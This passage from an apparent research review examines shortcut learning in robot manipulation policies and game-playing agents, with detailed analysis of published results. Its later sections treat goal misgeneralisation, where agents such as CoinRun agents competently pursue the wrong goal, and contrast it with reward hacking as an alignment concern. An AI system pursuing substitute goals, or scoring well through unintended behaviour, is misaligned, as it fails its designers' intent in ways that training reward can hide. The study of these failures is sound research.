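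If the image determined the instruction completely, both terms on the right of the equation would be zero for the true data, and the method would have nothing to raise. The method must therefore depend on some remaining ambiguity or on what the network learned in pretraining. In one of the real-robot tests, Lian and colleagues recorded demonstrations with four vegetables in the same scene, so the robot needed the instruction to choose between them. Successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 attempts. They regard collecting more ambiguous scenes as the more fundamental solution.

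Fang and colleagues left the trained policy alone and changed its output. Their method computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω·( a_with − a_without )

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence over the policy's actions than it normally has. On LIBERO-CF, this raised π0.5's success rate from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent, or to 21.7 per cent when a separately trained vision-only model supplied the second action. Without the separate model, OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, probably because the instruction changed its actions so little that there was hardly any difference to amplify.

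Exaggerating the instruction can backfire when the instruction is itself the cue. Zhang and colleagues examined this in π0.5 by blocking each of two routes through the network. One route carries the object's name into the image features, which then supply the object's location. The other carries the instruction directly to the part that generates the action. When they moved the requested object, the unmodified policy reached it in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image features reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked.

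The policy could therefore locate the moved object, but it usually relied more on the remembered position than on the object's visible position, much as Kirichenko and colleagues' classifiers relied more on the background than on the bird.

π0.5 generates an action by starting from noise and repeatedly following a predicted velocity v. Zhang and colleagues measure how much each route contributes to v by blocking it and recording the change. If g is the contribution of the route through the image and d that of the direct route, they replace v with

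v + 5g − d

This strengthens the first route and cancels the second, without retraining or outside information about the object's location. The table compares its average success rates with those of Fang and colleagues' method, using the version that needs no extra model.

| Policy | Original tasks | Moved objects | Changed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 31.7% | 29.6% |
| With the whole instruction exaggerated | 87.7% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
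| With the two routes adjusted separately | 95.2% | 44.7% | 34.3% |

Exaggerating the whole instruction helped a little when the request changed but not when the object moved. When the soup can moved, successful reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, mostly because the arm went to the butter now in the soup's old place. Zhang and colleagues chose the factor of 5 using some of the evaluation's starting states, so their method may have a slight advantage in this comparison.

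Their method also fails when the policy can't locate the object. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the network's attention to the name barely favored the right object, and neither strengthening the image route nor cancelling the direct route improved its reaching.

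## Rare manipulation tasks that oversampling does not rescue

Robot datasets contain many tasks with only a few demonstrations. A policy may fail at these tasks because it has too little to learn from, whether or not a cue also misleads it. *Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of long tail. The rare items in its data are whole tasks, and nobody has shown that a particular cue outweighs the relevant feature.

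The experiment used ten tasks from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark from the viewpoint experiments, and two training sets, one nearly balanced and one long-tailed. MiniVLA was fine-tuned on each set, and each resulting policy was tested 30 times per task with each of three random seeds.

| Task | Demonstrations, full set | Demonstrations, long-tailed set | Success, full set | Success, long-tailed set |
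|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside the plate, onto the plate | 46 | 46 | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Bowl beside the cookie box, onto the plate | 47 | 28 | 78.9% | 60.0% |
| Bowl on the cookie box, onto the plate | 45 | 19 | 63.3% | 45.6% |
| Ketchup into the basket | 42 | 15 | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| Alphabet soup into the basket | 47 | 11 | 68.9% | 14.4% |
| Plate to the front of the stove | 39 | 9 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
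| Bowl onto the cabinet | 47 | 8 | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Cream cheese into the bowl | 39 | 7 | 41.1% | 2.2% |
| Wine bottle onto the cabinet | 45 | 6 | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| Wine bottle onto the rack | 38 | 5 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

Success on the first task fell by 22 points even though it has 46 demonstrations in both sets, so a shortage of its own demonstrations can't be the reason. The long-tailed set is smaller overall (154 demonstrations against 435), and the two similar bowl tasks lost demonstrations that may have helped with this one. If both policies were trained for the same number of epochs, the long-tailed one also received about a third as many updates. Training on a balanced set of 154 demonstrations would have separated the effect of imbalance from that of having less data.

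The average for the long-tailed policy depends heavily on the test mix. With equal weight for each task it is 26.6 per cent (Zhu and colleagues give 26.5). If each task counts in proportion to its training demonstrations, the average is

(46 × 56.7 + 28 × 60.0 + … + 5 × 0.0) / 154 ≈ 41.8 per cent

This second figure was calculated from the published tables; Zhu and colleagues do not report it. An engineer who tested at training frequencies would see a success rate 15 points higher, even though the policy almost never completes the four rarest tasks, which would make up only 17 per cent of the test.

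### Drawing the same five demonstrations more often

The usual remedy is to oversample the rare tasks. Zhu and colleagues drew demonstrations of task j with probability

pⱼ = nⱼ^q / (n₁^q + n₂^q + … + n₁₀^q)

where nⱼ is the number of demonstrations of that task. Setting q to 1 gives uniform sampling of demonstrations, and setting it to 0 makes every task equally likely. The shares below follow from the formula.

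| q | Share of the most common task | Share of the rarest task | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no resampling) | 29.9% | 3.2% | 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 23.9% | 4.5% | 25.1% |
| 0.50 | 18.4% | 6.1% | 25.1% |
| 0.25 | 13.8% | 7.9% | 27.1% |

With q = 0.25, the rarest task has a weight of 5^0.25, or about 1.50, out of a total of 18.88, so it gets 7.9 per cent of the samples. Training uses each of its demonstrations about 2.4 times as often as before, but there are still only five of them, with the wine bottle in the same five starting positions.

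The best setting raised the success rate by 0.6 percentage points, or about five more successes in 900 attempts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that resampling duplicates data without adding the variety a policy needs to generalise. That is plausible, but they report only the average over all ten tasks, so oversampling may have improved some rare tasks while making common ones worse by a similar amount. They also did not try q = 0.

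*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* shows that if the overall training loss is L and a behaviour makes up a share ρ of the training samples, the loss on that behaviour is at most L/ρ. For the same L, resampling that raises the rarest task's share from 3.2 to 7.9 per cent lowers this limit from about 31L to 13L. But the limit applies only to loss on the training demonstrations, so a policy could imitate all five perfectly and still miss a bottle that stands somewhere else. Reweighting worked for driving policies that repeat their previous action because the recordings contained thousands of different moments at which the driver's action changed.

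### Cases in which oversampling helps

The same paper tested oversampling on a milder shortage. In the CALVIN benchmark, a robot arm had to lift a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced set had 21 demonstrations for each position, while the imbalanced sets had 9 for one position and 27 for each of the others. Success at the rare position dropped significantly with the imbalanced sets. Less data overall could not explain the drop, because every set had 63 demonstrations.

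Repeating the nine demonstrations until all positions had equal weight brought success close to the balanced level on the left and in the middle, but not on the right, where a switch often gets in the arm's way. The paper suggests that this harder position needs more varied demonstrations and that the policy overfitted to the repeated ones. Oversampling also matched a balanced set when one of two tasks, opening a drawer or moving a slider, had 10 demonstrations and the other had 20. These results are somewhat uncertain because the comparison is with the balanced set in the text but with the imbalanced set in a chart caption.

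In *ProMix*, Sima, Xue and Guo (2026) found a benefit on real robots. They divided about 9,500 recordings from Open X-Embodiment into seven groups by robot and type of task. Half of the recordings show table wiping and 4 per cent show cup stacking.

| How training weights the groups | Average success | Success on peg insertion |
|---|---|---|
| By size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equally | 68.4% | 51.4% |
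| By hand | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 72.3% |

Equal weights raise cup stacking's share by a factor of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the rarest LIBERO task. But cup stacking has 368 recordings, so it is not short of data even though it is rare in this collection.

Re-Mix and ProMix both learn the weights by comparing a policy's loss on each group with that of a reference policy, and they favour groups where the policy does worse than the reference. They use a reference because a high loss may only reflect noisy demonstrations. In an example from Sima and colleagues, both policies have a loss of 0.90 on a noisy group, while on a learnable group the policy has 0.60 and the reference 0.50. Weighting by the difference favours the learnable group, whereas weighting by raw loss would favour the noisy one, where no improvement is possible. When Sima and colleagues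 removed the reference policy, success on the worst group fell from 68.5 to 54.2 per cent.

Reweighting against a reference model can also give too much weight to poor demonstrations. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* reports that when a third of the block-lifting demonstrations were poor, Re-Mix gave them 53 per cent of the weight, and the resulting policy did worse than one trained without reweighting.

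Oversampling can even create a shortcut. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2023) used the same sampling formula for image classifiers. On handwritten digits, where the most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest, sampling classes equally raised accuracy on the rarest ones from 0 to 77.7 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which contains photographs with varied backgrounds, it lowered overall accuracy from 39.1 to 34.1 per cent.

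Shi and colleagues coloured the digits to test whether irrelevant content caused the difference. Each common digit appeared in ten colours, while each rare digit appeared in only one. Equal sampling now did worse than uniform sampling on both common and rare digits. Colour had become a cue for the rare digits, and drawing those images more often strengthened it. They also changed about a quarter of the labels at random in the coloured version, so colour may not explain the whole difference. A robot trained on five demonstrations of a task faces a similar risk, because any detail that happens to appear in all five will predict the movement.

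### Failures before and after reaching the object

To find the cause of the failures, Zhu and colleagues divided each attempt into an approach phase, which ends when the gripper is next to the object, and an execution phase, which covers the rest. For each phase, they calculated the relative risk, which is the failure rate of the policy trained on the long-tailed set divided by that of the policy trained on the full set. The failure rate for execution counts only attempts that reached the object.

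Across the seven rarest tasks, the geometric mean of the relative risks was 401 per cent for the approach and 164 per cent for execution. Reaching an object depends on judging where it is relative to the arm, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that scarce data damages the policy's "spatial reasoning".

The ratios exaggerate the difference between the two phases. The average failure rates below are calculated from the published results, which list execution failures as a share of all attempts. The 164 per cent figure requires converting those failures to a share of the attempts that reached the object.

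| Phase | Failure, full set | Failure, long-tailed set | Increase | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 13% | 44% | 31 points | 401% |
| Execution, once at the object | 51% | 81% | 30 points | 164% |

Failure rose by about the same number of percentage points in both phases. The relative risk is higher for the approach because its failure rate started much lower. For execution, the relative risk would have been only about 214 per cent even if the long-tailed policy had failed every time it reached an object. The relative risk for the approach also depends heavily on the alphabet soup task, where failed approaches rose from 2 in 90 attempts to 29. Without that task, it would be about 324 per cent.

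We can also estimate how much each phase contributed to the lost success. If the long-tailed policy had reached objects as often as the fully trained one but executed no better than before, its average success on the seven tasks would have risen from 14.8 to only 17.4 per cent. With the full policy's execution and its own poorer approach, it would have reached 27.4 per cent. These estimates assume that execution would succeed as often in the extra attempts that reached the object as in the existing ones, which may not be true. Still, the figures don't support treating the approach as the main bottleneck.

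A failed approach can also have causes other than poor spatial reasoning. The policy may have misjudged the position of the right object, but it may instead have failed to recognise that object or sent the arm to a different one. Zhu and colleagues counted the failures but did not report where the arm went.

### How to tell scarcity from a shortcut

The policy may have learned a shortcut. Judging by their instructions, the five rarest tasks come from Goal, the part of LIBERO where all tasks share one scene. Pushing the plate has nine demonstrations, the most of the five, and its success rate barely fell. Moving the bowl onto the cabinet has eight, but its success rate fell from 52.2 per cent to zero, and the arm failed to reach the bowl in 93 per cent of attempts. One fewer demonstration can hardly explain this difference. A policy that had learned to go to the plate whenever it saw this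 scene would produce this pattern, although the bowl task may just need more demonstrations than the plate task.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, argue that policies fall back on movements from common tasks when they can't find the visual evidence for a rare one. They placed one object to the left of a container and another to the right. The common task was to pick up the left object and the rare task was to pick up the right one. They instructed the policy to do the rare task and measured

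P(left) / ( P(left) + P(right) )

where P is the probability that the policy gives to clear movements in each direction. A value above one half means that it favours the common task. The value rose as they increased the ratio of common to rare demonstrations from 1 to 20. Hiding the relevant parts of the image also increased it. When they swapped which object was common, the preference reversed, so the arm did not simply favour one side.

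However, they raised the ratio by removing demonstrations of the rare task. Imbalance and scarcity therefore grew together, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

A better test would vary the number of common demonstrations while holding fixed both the number of rare ones, at say five, and the number of updates on the rare task. Otherwise, adding common data would leave the rare task with fewer updates. If scarcity is the only problem, more common demonstrations should not hurt performance on the rare task and might improve it, but if the policy falls back on common movements, they should make it reach for the common object more often.

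Another useful experiment would give the rare task a fixed share of training, filled with either five repeated demonstrations or forty different ones. If the policy succeeds only with the forty, that would point to a lack of variety in the five. In both experiments, researchers should record what the arm does when it fails. Narrowly missing the requested object suggests that the policy has not learned the movement well enough, while reaching accurately for the common object suggests a shortcut.

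### New approaches made from common tasks

Zhu and colleagues proposed Approaching-Phase Augmentation to add variety without collecting more demonstrations. It has three steps:

1. Take successful demonstrations of common tasks and keep only the part before the gripper closes on the object.
2. Replace the object with one from a rare task, such as a wine bottle where the bowl stood. The new object keeps the old one's position but takes its orientation from the rare task. In simulation, a program swaps the object and renders the scene again. For real recordings, an object detector finds the original object and an image editor paints in the new one.
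3. Label the new recordings "approach the wine bottle" and rewrite the original instructions in the form "approach the wine bottle", then the remaining steps. Train on both together.

Because the new recordings stop before the gripper touches anything, the object's weight and shape don't have to suit the original movement.

Average success in simulation rose from 26.5 to 36.1 per cent with six new recordings per task. It reached 28.8 per cent with three. With nine it was 32.0 per cent, possibly because too many partial recordings skew training towards the approach phase. The method also outperformed ordinary training when Zhu and colleagues shuffled which tasks were common.

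Neither part worked alone. Success was 26.0 per cent with only the rewritten instructions and 26.9 per cent with only the new recordings. Zhu and colleagues argue that the policy needs the matching instructions to use the new images. If the partial recordings were labelled with the instruction for the whole task, they may also have taught the arm to stop once it reached the object.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on six tasks on a real robot arm, with 20, 13, 9, 6, 5 and 4 demonstrations. The augmentation raised the success rate from 39.1 to 54.1 per cent, or from about 47 to about 65 of 120 attempts.

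These gains fit the scarcity explanation, since the policy sees rare objects in more positions. But the new recordings also show a wine bottle in a scene that otherwise appears only with the bowl. They contradict any rule that picks the task from the scene, much like new data that breaks the link between camera viewpoint and task. Shi and colleagues' remedy for image classifiers, which pastes backgrounds from common classes onto images of rare ones, has the same two effects. The gains therefore don't show whether the augmentation worked by reducing scarcity or by breaking the shortcut.

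### A second set of results on the same benchmark

Chen and colleagues repeated the MiniVLA experiment with the same numbers of demonstrations and added a method of their own. It finds the tenth of the image patches that matter most to both the instruction and the action, according to the network's attention, and runs the policy again with those patches hidden. If z⁺ is the output for the full image and z⁻ the output with the patches hidden, training applies an additional loss to

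z⁺ − 0.3·z⁻

so that the policy has to get more of the right action from the hidden patches. This loss has a weight of 1 for the rarest task and 0 for the most common. A separate loss trains the policy to act correctly from the partly hidden image, whatever the task. The averages below are calculated from their results for each task.

| Training on the long-tailed set | Seven most common tasks | Three rarest tasks | All ten |
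|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.3% | 16.2% | 40.8% |
| With Approaching-Phase Augmentation | 59.2% | 11.3% | 44.8% |
| With Chen and colleagues' method | 65.6% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Approaching-Phase Augmentation helped less here than in the original paper, and it lowered average success on the three rarest tasks. Most of that drop came from the task of moving the wine bottle onto the cabinet, where success fell from 38.1 to 20.9 per cent.

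The two papers also report different results for ordinary training. Moving the bowl onto the cabinet succeeded in 36.7 per cent of attempts here and in none for Zhu and colleagues. The sharp difference between the plate and bowl tasks therefore did not recur, which weakens the tentative evidence of a shortcut. Success on the most common task was higher with the long-tailed set than with the full one (68.4 against 56.6 per cent), whereas Zhu and colleagues found the opposite. Results for single tasks on this benchmark evidently depend on more than the number of demonstrations.

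Chen and colleagues' method had the best average, and on two real robot arms it beat Approaching-Phase Augmentation by 6 to 8 points, though they did not test ordinary training there. The gains don't closely match their explanation, because success rose from 68.4 to 80.0 per cent on the most common task, which gets no weight in the additional loss, but only from 0 to 2.4 per cent on the rarest, which gets full weight. When they removed the separate loss on partly hidden images, performance stayed close to that of ordinary training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on incomplete images, which adds variety for every task but can't add examples of a wine bottle in a new place.

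## Game agents that go where the goal usually was

The agents in this section learn online, from their own experience of playing a game, with no fixed dataset. They belong here because the experimenters could directly set the decisive share, meaning how often the cue and the relevant feature disagree. A game can generate as many levels as an engineer wants, and a single setting controls this share.

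### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the coin is the only source of reward.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and tested it on new ones with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The final version of the paper appeared in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

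Here the coin is the relevant feature and the end of the level is the cue. The decisive share in training was zero, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the rewards equally well, like shape and position in the images of stars and moons. Koch and colleagues suggest that the network learned to reach the end because doing so requires only the simple behaviour of moving right.

The coin collection rate is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running to the right often bumps into the coin on the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up paper named after the game, an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

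Koch and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. An agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Gupta and colleagues later adapted this design for their offline Maze experiment. Another agent, trained to fetch a yellow gem, almost always went to the star when it had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Training had given it no reason to prefer colour or shape, so neither choice is clearly a mistake.

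In a third game, the agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

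### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Koch and colleagues then trained a series of CoinRun agents, with the coin placed randomly 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the time. They tested every agent with the coin always placed randomly and counted how often the agent missed the coin and reached the end. Agents did this less often when the coin had been placed randomly more often in training.

One reader, commenting on the post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (Koch and Langosco, 2021), took its chart to show that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of levels had cut these failures to about a third. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 2 per cent as enough to prevent the failure, which seems too strong if a third of the failures remained.

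The share of levels that distinguished seeking the coin from running right was probably smaller than 2 per cent. If an agent that runs right collects a randomly placed coin more than half the time, it fails on fewer than half of the random levels. When 2 per cent of levels place the coin randomly, those failures make up less than 1 per cent of all levels.

As the share rose, the agent also died or got stuck more often, so the fall in missed coins overstates the improvement in reward. The same reader suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it is skilled enough to do anything else, but nobody tested this.

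*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment but varied how far the coin moved instead of how often. Training with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The training levels didn't need to cover the test positions, much as recordings of a third object taught a robot arm to follow instructions about the other two.

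### Why a competent failure is worse

This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one training rewarded. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, began studying it for two reasons.

An agent that stops acting competently in a new situation can cause accidents, but Koch and colleagues argue that one that capably pursues the wrong objective can do arbitrarily badly by the intended measure, and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. A correct reward doesn't prevent this failure. CoinRun rewarded agents only for reaching the coin, which was exactly what the designers wanted. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly through behaviour the designers didn't intend. A CoinRun agent that runs past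 the coin scores badly, but only once the coin has been moved, so the problem doesn't show up in its training reward.

Koch and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but left people wanting food and friendship. They expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the true goal or provide more frequent reward. They acknowledge that their experiments show only that such failures exist, not that they will occur in problems of practical interest.

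### A goal or a shortcut in perception

A more modest explanation is that the CoinRun agent has an ordinary shortcut in perception and no goal in any richer sense. It may have learned to recognise the coin only next to the end wall, or just to press "right". On this view, calling the end of the level its goal adds little to Geirhos and colleagues' description of image classifiers.

Koch and colleagues partly accept this. They define an agent's goal as whatever objective is useful for predicting its behaviour, and they do not assume that the network represents one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also regard goal misgeneralisation as similar to shortcut learning, but they emphasise a shortcut reward function rather than a shortcut policy.

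Evidence from inside the network gives some support to the perceptual explanation. Koch and Langosco found that one internal feature seemed to detect coins when they were always at the end, but no single feature did so consistently once the coins had moved. The network also estimates how much reward will follow, and this estimate rose much more when the agent was about to reach the end wall than when it saw a coin.

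This evidence is not conclusive. Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that the network was trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test images were less familiar to it than the researchers had realised. He also noted that the coin could matter less either because the network detects it less strongly or because later layers give it less weight. The measurements could not distinguish between these two faults.

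The behaviour of the keys-and-chests agent is harder to explain by perception alone. It evidently recognised both objects, since it collected keys and opened chests, but it gave too much priority to the keys. "It values keys" is a useful summary of its behaviour across many mazes, whatever the network represents. However, its attempts to reach the inventory look like a perceptual mistake.

Under either explanation, training has to make the agent respond to the coin in levels where the coin is not at the end. The distinction matters more for predicting how a capable agent would act in an unfamiliar situation, but these small games provide little evidence about that.

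### What a good average can hide

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few decisive levels may not be enough. Let a be the probability of a decisive level, and R the reward that an agent loses on it by pursuing the wrong goal. If the agent does as well as possible on every other level, its average loss is

a × R + (1 − a) × 0 = aR

Real training never finds the exact optimum. Suppose it stops at a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If aR is at most ε, training may return the policy with the wrong goal.

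Regret is the best reward achievable on a level minus the reward the policy gets there. With a = 0.01, R = 1 and ε = 0.02, a policy that pursues the wrong goal has an average regret of only 0.01, which is half the tolerance. The table compares it with two policies that pursue the right goal, one of which is a little slow and loses 0.015 on every level.

| Policy | Average loss | Largest regret on any level |
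|---|---|---|
| Right goal, perfect | 0 | 0 |
| Right goal, slightly slow | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Wrong goal | 0.01 | 1 |

All three policies pass a test that allows an average loss of 0.02, and the policy with the wrong goal ranks above the slow one. If the test instead limits the largest regret to 0.02, the policy with the wrong goal fails with 50 times the allowed regret, while the other two still pass.

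Adding decisive levels helps only gradually. At a = 0.05, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses 0.05 and no longer passes the average test. But a policy that pursues the wrong goal on 40 per cent of the decisive levels loses 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is just within the tolerance.

In the condition that Wen and colleagues gave for driving policies, the shortcut had the lower loss, but here perfectly pursuing the right goal always earns a higher average reward. The difference is too small to guarantee that approximate training will find the right goal. The argument also doesn't determine which of the acceptable policies training will produce, which depends on how easily the network learns the cue.

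### A guarantee for the worst level

The formal result has two parts, and both allow the mix of levels to change after training. The first assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Let b be the share of levels in use that are decisive, and suppose that some policy which is perfect for the wrong goal loses more than C on each decisive level. If a is no greater than ε, there is a policy whose average training reward is within ε of the best possible, but which pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use and loses more than bC on average. With b = 0.9 and C = 0.8, the average loss is more than 0.72.

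The second part is about minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Any policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best average reward for every mix of the same levels.

In their proof, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can see everything about the level, so a single policy could in principle do the best possible thing on each one. The smallest achievable maximum regret is therefore zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on every level, so its average regret is at most ε for any mix of levels. Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best for every mix must have a maximum regret of at most ε.

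Several conditions limit what this guarantees in practice:

- The engineer must be able to train on decisive levels once the search has found them, and the reward there must be correct.
- Something has to find the level with the largest regret. If the search falls short by η, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.
- If the agent can't see the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable. Two levels might look identical but require opposite actions, and the guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on the mix in use.

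Unavoidable regret can also stop learning. According to *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024), once regret has fallen to its bound on all levels, the search keeps choosing levels where regret can't fall any further, even if the agent could still improve on other levels.

The search has to compare an agent's reward with the best achievable reward. If it selected levels by lowest reward alone, it would choose mazes in which walls seal off the cheese, because every policy gets zero there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training on the lowest-reward levels, and the resulting agents did not perform capably in any levels. A sealed maze has zero regret, so a search for high regret would not select it. Worst-group training uses the loss without subtracting the best achievable value, so it could similarly concentrate on a group that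 no model can fit.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games they built, in which an agent controls a mouse. They varied the share of decisive levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested every agent on decisive levels.

Their standard method was domain randomisation, which draws new levels from a fixed distribution throughout training. The last column gives the approximate share at which agents trained this way began to generalise correctly.

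| Game | Usual levels | Decisive levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese in a random place | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels. On decisive levels, the reward for the wrong goal rose as the true reward fell, so the agents had not simply lost the ability to navigate.

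A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the first result. Training lasted 200 million steps. If each level lasted 128 steps, the agent saw about 1.6 million levels, and a share of 1 per cent would have put the cheese in a random place in roughly 15,600 of them. The robot policies in the last section had as few as five demonstrations of a rare task. This agent had thousands of varied levels in which following the cheese and going to its usual place led to different results, and it still did not reliably learn to follow the cheese.

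The regret-based methods also draw levels from the same distribution, but they choose which ones to train on:

1. Generate a batch of levels and estimate the agent's regret on each.
2. Keep those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096 levels.
3. Train on levels from the store and update their estimates.
4. In the more advanced method, called ACCEL, also make small random changes to these levels and keep the results that have high regret.

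In the main experiments, the changes in step 4 moved walls or the mouse's starting position but never turned an ordinary level into a decisive one. They could still make many variants of a decisive level already in the store.

The standard regret estimate was the highest reward the agent had achieved on a level minus its current average reward on that level. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the best possible reward exactly, which is feasible in a small maze but rarely elsewhere.

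In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly with 1 per cent decisive levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three games at every share of decisive levels above zero, even one in 100,000. But regret-based training took about 80 minutes in the two cheese games, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because the agent had to play extra levels to estimate regret.

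### Where the search failed

When the share of decisive levels fell too low, agents pursued the wrong goal again under every method except ACCEL with exact regret. That method failed only when there were no decisive levels at all, because it can't keep a level it has never drawn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese to a random place, the agent generalised correctly even when the share was zero, but those moves create decisive levels. In another version, each change reset the cheese to the corner with its usual frequency, so most copies of a decisive level became ordinary again and the agent did worse.

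In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the standard regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Suppose the best possible reward on a level is 3, but the agent wastes time on keys and has never scored more than 2. If its current average is also 2, the estimated regret is 0, but the true regret is 1. The search then passes over a level that would correct the agent. The agent is especially unlikely to get a high score by chance in levels with few chests, and ACCEL's flexibility seems to have made the problem worse.

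Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents in one maze with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents scored badly at certain positions despite doing well elsewhere, so an average can hide failures even when it covers only decisive levels.

Other work addresses both weaknesses of the search. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. Monette and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that the guarantees for earlier methods apply only if training converges, and offer an algorithm that provably converges when the agent and the search have exactly opposed aims. Convergence alone would not fix Keys and Chests, because the search there was maximising a misleading estimate.

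### Without a level generator

The argument about averages applies unchanged to a fixed dataset. If 2 per cent of recorded junctions are decisive, a policy trained to within two percentage points of the best possible accuracy may still follow the brake-light rule.

The guarantee is harder to transfer to a dataset because it covers every level the generator can produce, including those the agent never saw. A dataset contains only a sample, and a large network can reduce its regret on every recorded example by memorising the exceptions, as Sagawa and colleagues found with photographs.

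Gupta and colleagues' active sampling is the closest offline counterpart to choosing levels by regret, since both use a score to pick which examples to revisit. But a game agent can replay a level to measure what its current policy earns there. An offline agent has only the recorded driver's rewards, so it must use a model to estimate both its own reward and the best achievable reward, and that model may have learned the same shortcut.

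Editing recordings can partly replace ACCEL's changes to levels. For example, a program could paint out the car ahead at a red light, turning an aligned example into a decisive one because only the light is left to explain the stop. But someone has to know that the driver would still have stopped without the car, and therefore that the light was the reason for stopping. Games don't require this knowledge, because the rules still give the correct reward after the cheese has moved.
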